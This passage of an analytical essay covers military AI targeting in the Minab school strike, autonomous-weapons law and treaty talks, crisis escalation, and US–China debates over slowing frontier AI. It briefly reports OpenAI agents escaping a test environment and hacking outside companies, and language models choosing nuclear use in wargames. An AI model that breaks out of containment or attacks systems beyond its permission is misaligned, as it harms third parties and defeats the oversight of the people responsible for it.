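Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). So the software appears to have passed on an error from the database and helped the military work too fast for people to catch it. There is no evidence that the software launched a missile by itself or ignored correct information. David Petraeus, a retired general, thinks a person made the final decision, but he was not involved. It is not publicly known which part of Maven recommended the site or whether Claude was involved.

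Former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", and Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Military Times, agrees. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and nobody had updated the databases that should have caught the error.

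But this defence of the software leaves out the pace of targeting. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. Maven made it possible to attack that many targets without those people. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. The company has since added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

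Rivalry does not explain the staff cuts well. The 90% cut left fewer than 20 people, so there were fewer than 200 before, in a department that employs nearly three million. Keeping them would hardly have weakened the United States against China or Russia. The office Hegseth cut had also been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not attack. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. The lists mostly protect foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, but more than 120 Democratic members of Congress put some pressure on Hegseth by demanding an explanation. By November Palantir was stressing civilian protection in its marketing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this change with a divided Washington.

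### What the laws of war already require

International humanitarian law, the treaties and custom that govern fighting, applies to every weapon. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain, and they must take all feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military.

The naval buildings on the school's block were a lawful target, as Just Security points out, but the school was not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the recklessness or intent that a war crime requires.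 A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. No court is likely to try the case soon, since neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote them in January 2023. The rules require weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can do so by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive therefore doesn't ban weapons that kill without human approval, though people often describe it that way.

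The directive mainly controls how the Pentagon approves weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and a similar panel must approve them before soldiers use them. Developers must test them in realistic conditions. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack do not need this approval, and neither do weapons that only pursue a target a person has chosen, such as most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

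The directive does restrain the military, and the United States was the first country to adopt such a policy. But a defense secretary can rewrite it, and because it covers only weapons, it does little to limit software like Maven that recommends targets to people.

### Declarations without legal force

Governments have also made promises that nobody can enforce.

| Declaration | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
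|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| American declaration on responsible military use of AI, 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024, including Britain, France and Ukraine | China, Russia and India |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
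| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | The United States and China |

The texts contain mild commitments to keep people responsible for decisions, train operators and test systems properly, yet the number of signatories fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma.

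### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose consensus rule also obstructed bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Its 128 parties have not agreed on a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

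Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to start negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a treaty added to the convention) for 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the UN.

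Counts of the states that support a treaty vary with how support is defined. Fifty states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counted more than 70 in favour of starting negotiations. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states during the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

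The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately delayed it by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026) tracked the wording through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's blog belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| When | What the draft told governments to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
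| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Later that night | Agree on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" as well as to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference adopted a final version, which a group of government experts will work on in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether to make the text binding, and every member will again have a veto.

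Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Their view has some support, because the experts' previous task was to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument, and now they must produce the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can also lead to a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly told a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

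Critics think Russia and the United States have gained two years to build the weapons. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty must negotiate it elsewhere. They could use the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or a separate conference like those of the Oslo Process, though Russia and the United States could refuse to sign the result.

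### Is a new treaty needed?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms and thinks each government should apply the existing law itself. One good argument for this position is that the weapons might spare civilians. A drone that recognises a tank and dives into it may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. A treaty could also constrain governments that obey it while others cheat.

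Supporters of binding rules answer that the drafters of the existing law assumed a person would weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but whether their deaths would be excessive is a moral judgment. If a weapon picks the wrong target, it may also be impossible to convict anyone, because the commander did not choose the target and the programmer did not foresee the mistake. The Red Cross therefore wants binding rules that keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

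Both supporters and opponents of new rules could cite the Minab strike. Existing law already required the military to verify the target, so a new rule might have added little, but the existing law failed to protect the children. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike, because as far as anyone knows a person approved it.

### Do stronger militaries oppose limits?

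Russia, the United States and Israel resisted a binding timetable most openly. All three make advanced drones and have recently used them in war. None of the seven countries that led the campaign for a treaty is a major military power, and the same division appeared over landmines.

Several countries do not fit this pattern. France and Germany have large arms industries and a growing fear of Russia, yet they joined the call for a strict mandate, while Britain did not. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a stronger neighbour, has wanted a ban for more than a decade. It may hope that a treaty would hold back India, whose technology industry is much larger. China says it favours a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so it would have to give up almost nothing.

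The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against one in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Its lead in AI cannot explain the change, because it was well ahead of Russia throughout. Russia, which trails in AI, also objected more stubbornly in Geneva than the United States did.

### Three possible limits

Lamberth and Scharre's review of past arms control found that a weapon's military value usually outweighs its horror. They also found that a limit is workable only if governments can tell clearly what it forbids and have some way to check that others comply. In the Second World War, the belligerents mostly kept to a simple rule against using poison gas on the battlefield, but their early restraint in bombing cities collapsed, partly because bombers aiming at military targets often hit homes. These two criteria give very different results for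 three limits on AI.

| | No autonomous weapons that target people | Human control of nuclear launch | No military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Considerable and growing | Low for most nuclear powers | Enormous |
| Perceived horror | High | Very high | Low for most uses |
| Clarity of the limit | Fair | Good | Very poor |
| Ability to check | Poor | Poor | Very poor |
| Prospects | A treaty without the main military powers | Good, at least as a declaration | Almost none |

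A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow systems that shoot down missiles or attack tanks. Armies would lose the ability to hunt infantry with drones where jamming cuts off the pilots, which matters a lot in Ukraine. Tanks also have people inside, and trucks may carry soldiers or civilians, so it isn't always clear which weapons the ban would cover. Verifying compliance would be even harder. Depending on its software, the same drone could require a pilot to choose the target or select one automatically, and the wreckage might not show which had happened. The ban could still make such weapons shameful and harder to buy, as the landmine treaty did for mines.

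Governments give up much less by keeping humans in control of nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France had already stated this principle when the American and Chinese presidents agreed on it in 2024. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't need a computer to retaliate immediately. Inspectors could not verify the promise without seeing a government's most secret systems, but governments have little to gain by breaking it, though one that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might disagree. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if Moscow had been destroyed, but even then it seems to have kept people in the process. Governments can also keep the promise while using AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack.

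A ban on all military AI would cover AI used for translation, aircraft maintenance and spam filtering. Nobody finds these uses horrible, and civilian offices use the same software. Under such a ban, governments would give up large benefits unrelated to attacking anyone.

### How fast could a crisis escalate?

If two navies let software answer attacks and each response took five seconds, ten responses would take 50 seconds. If officers instead took ten minutes to decide on each response, ten would take 100 minutes, which is long enough for the two governments to telephone each other.

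Financial markets have already had an accident involving automated systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official investigation found that high-speed trading programs had passed the same contracts back and forth, trading 27,000 of them in 14 seconds. The fall stopped after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but no equivalent body can pause two rival armed forces.

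Automated weapons have also killed people by mistake. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which could identify and fire at aircraft with little human input, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Nobody shot back because the jets were on the same side as the batteries, but the same mistake against a Chinese or Russian aircraft could have started a battle.

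A person with time to doubt the machine can prevent such mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov may not have been all that prevented a war, since his superiors might also have decided not to retaliate if he had passed on the warning.

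Experiments give weaker evidence. In a 2020 RAND wargame about a crisis in East Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. The models might have acted differently if real lives had been at stake, and newer ones may behave differently. No government has said it would let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but staff under pressure might follow a model's advice, just as some at Central Command seem to have relied on Maven.

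Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis, because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved a strike in response, then called it off shortly before it was due, saying that killing about 150 people would not have been proportionate. The strike would have been harder to stop if the aircraft had carried a crew. But Trump could change his mind only because the strike still needed a president's order and he had hours to withdraw it.

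## The American lead in AI and the 2026 proposals to slow development

American companies make the best publicly available AI models, and they have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. In 2026 some of the people who build those models asked the US government to help slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early December Congress had passed none of their proposals, and President Trump had signed only a voluntary agreement with the companies.

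### How far ahead is the United States?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a rough measure of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI had found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar" and still an adviser, put the overall lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

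The lead in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American one's capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's use more electricity for the same work.

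A 14-fold disadvantage in computing power should put China more than a few months behind. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would need nearly four halvings, or about 30 months, to match the leader through better methods alone.

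The actual gap is smaller than the comparison of computing power suggests, partly because Chinese developers can study American papers and products, and copying takes less computing power than discovery. Epoch AI also compared two sites rather than two countries, and companies use much of their capacity to serve customers instead of training new models. Benchmark scores, by contrast, understate the gap because they leave out models that American companies have built but not released. They also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. With 14 times the computing power, a company could put roughly 14 times as many copies of the same model to work on research or cyberattacks.

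### The employees' letter, Amodei's plan and the proposed ban

The calls for restraint followed several alarming events listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April Anthropic said that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause development worldwide, and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

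A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments must prepare early, because otherwise they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

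Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed binding tests of frontier models, similar to aviation safety rules. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
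- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.
- The government could block dangerous training.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

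Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that the list of traits would make some existing AI illegal. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

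### Would a waiting period give up the lead?

A 90-day wait would delay a company by less than 90 days, because its staff could keep working with the older model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the work done in 90 days with the older model would have taken 60 days with the new one, so the company loses 30 days. Three such waits would use up a three-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They would probably slow down somewhat, since they would have less American work to copy.

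Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that learns partly from the leader's advances. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. For the model to fit these numbers, copying has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at first. The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements of China.

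This model gives some support to the idea that a lead gives a country time to be careful. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both countries stop. But these percentages are based on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from its rival's AI. If the rival continues to the end, a pause by the leader lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

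A rule like Amodei's waiting period does worse. Gan tests a requirement that the leader do its research with a model that is some months old. When only the leader's AI is counted, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. When a racing rival is included, the rule raises the overall chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in development, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. If both countries always finish, the rule lowers the chance from 99% to 97%. Gan's delay may differ in length from Amodei's, but the result is a good reason to seek Chinese cooperation before imposing a delay.

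### Sacks's objections

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a company was shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. The two had already argued about this in August, when Amodei replied that the effect of rules depends on their content and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

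Some supporters of regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself. Compulsory testing could favour large companies, as the EU's AI Act may. The waiting period would work against them, at least at first, because it would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model.

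Sacks would rely on companies' own caution and on lawsuits. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to requiring government approval. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

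Liability works for harms that a company can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, and a court would order payment only after the damage was done. A company that slows down alone may also lose its customers to competitors that don't, and the employees wanted the government to solve this problem.

His other objection is that rules would let China catch up, because Beijing would not slow down in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* answers that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Beijing's targets are consistent with this, since they mainly concern how many companies use AI, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek says its goal is artificial general intelligence. American planners also cannot assume that China's aims will stay the same if it gets a chance to lead.

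The Trump administration has been willing to risk some of the American lead in AI. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But a government willing to sell computing power to its rival has less reason to say that a few weeks of testing would slow American developers too much.

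### What Washington has done

The discovery of Mythos's abilities led the Trump administration to take on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper. Trump also issued an executive order on AI. In June, Amodei wanted the government to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

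On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company can break its promises without a legal penalty. The White House was considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

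Congress has not passed a law to slow frontier development. The Senate bill under negotiation in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, which may improve the plan's chances, though Trump could veto a bill.

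While the United States has led in AI, companies have requested restraint, but the government has exercised very little. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a view that makes any delay look risky. The companies' requests came after particular incidents, and nothing suggests that a growing lead prompted them. Leaders of the leading companies had seen their own systems misbehave, and many of their staff feared the consequences.

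### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the two governments announced no agreement on it.

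During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

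In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue between the US and China was under way. Neither government has announced a limit on its own AI development as a result.

An incident channel between the US and China could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. The channel would require very little from either government, and no inspectors.

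### What China proposes

China's main proposals concern who gets to develop AI and who makes the rules. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It supports a central role for the United Nations, risk-based testing, and human control of AI. It opposes "technological monopolies" and attempts to cut countries off from the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip restrictions.

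Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. An action plan China published at the same time includes help for poorer countries, shared safety standards and support for open-source models. A Chinese national safety framework issued that September lists loss of human control over AI as a risk and recommends ways to keep people in charge.

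According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the 2026 visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But these Chinese proposals do not include a pause or a limit on computing power. Fewer chip restrictions and more open-source models would also help China catch up, much as continued restrictions help the United States stay ahead. Each side wants rules that protect its position, though this does not make either insincere about safety.

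### How long could the two countries check a pause?

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and allow training only in audited data centres. Inspectors would count chips and check the centres, and researchers would share their work openly.

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots from a sample of chips against the training run the developer had declared. They would also have to track chips after they left the factory, so that nobody could assemble a secret data centre. Such checks might reveal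 commercial or military secrets, the obstacle Coe and Vaynman found in other arms control.

Gan also warns that both countries can keep adding chips even if they stop improving their models. The visible gap between their models would stay the same, but a secret programme that started later in the pause would have more computing power, so it would catch up faster and leave the other country less time to respond.

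In the numerical example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but only 1 if the rival does, because the rival then restarts. Inspectors need about a 32% chance of detecting cheating before the cheater catches up, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

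A 32% chance costs more to achieve when there is less time. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. In the table, computing power doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Price of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
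| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The price reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original price. In this model, at least, a large lead in computing power makes an agreement easier to keep.

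Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring prices for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The prices also leave out the danger of exposing secrets. When the example uses the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before then, neither country would believe the other's threat to restart the race, because racing looks too deadly. The general point about computing power is more secure than the dates, and it suggests that the agreement could be strengthened by also stopping both countries from adding chips. A late secret programme would then have no more computing power than an early one. But this would restrict ordinary AI services as well as new models, so companies and customers would have more to lose.

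### Which harms would a slowdown reduce?

These proposals mostly concern disasters that would also hurt the people who govern. The tests Amodei wants cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such harms have a high w in the earlier condition for restraint, because a president could die in an engineered pandemic or lose power to an uncontrolled AI. If the American government still will not accept binding limits, it must either doubt the danger or value winning highly.

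Few of the proposals deal with surveillance or discrimination. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let states continue to regulate matters outside a federal safety law, such as child safety and consumer protection. The company also wants wage insurance and a larger safety net for people who lose work to AI. Those measures might reduce unrest, but they would compensate people for the effects of AI without limiting AI itself. Slower development could help indirectly by giving workers time to retrain and legislators time to write rules.

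Even if China and the United States fully observed a pause in building stronger models, both governments could keep using the systems they have. In one week in 2017, police in Xinjiang used software that mostly followed simple rules to detain thousands of people. American agencies can already buy location records and use language models to sort people.

Some of the proposed powers could increase the risk that the government abuses its power at home. A government that can block a model for safety reasons could threaten to block one because its developer refused to help with surveillance. Judge Lin found that officials had already used supply-chain powers to punish Anthropic for its criticism. A law that let the government stop a model's training would therefore need a narrow definition of danger and a quick appeal to a court.
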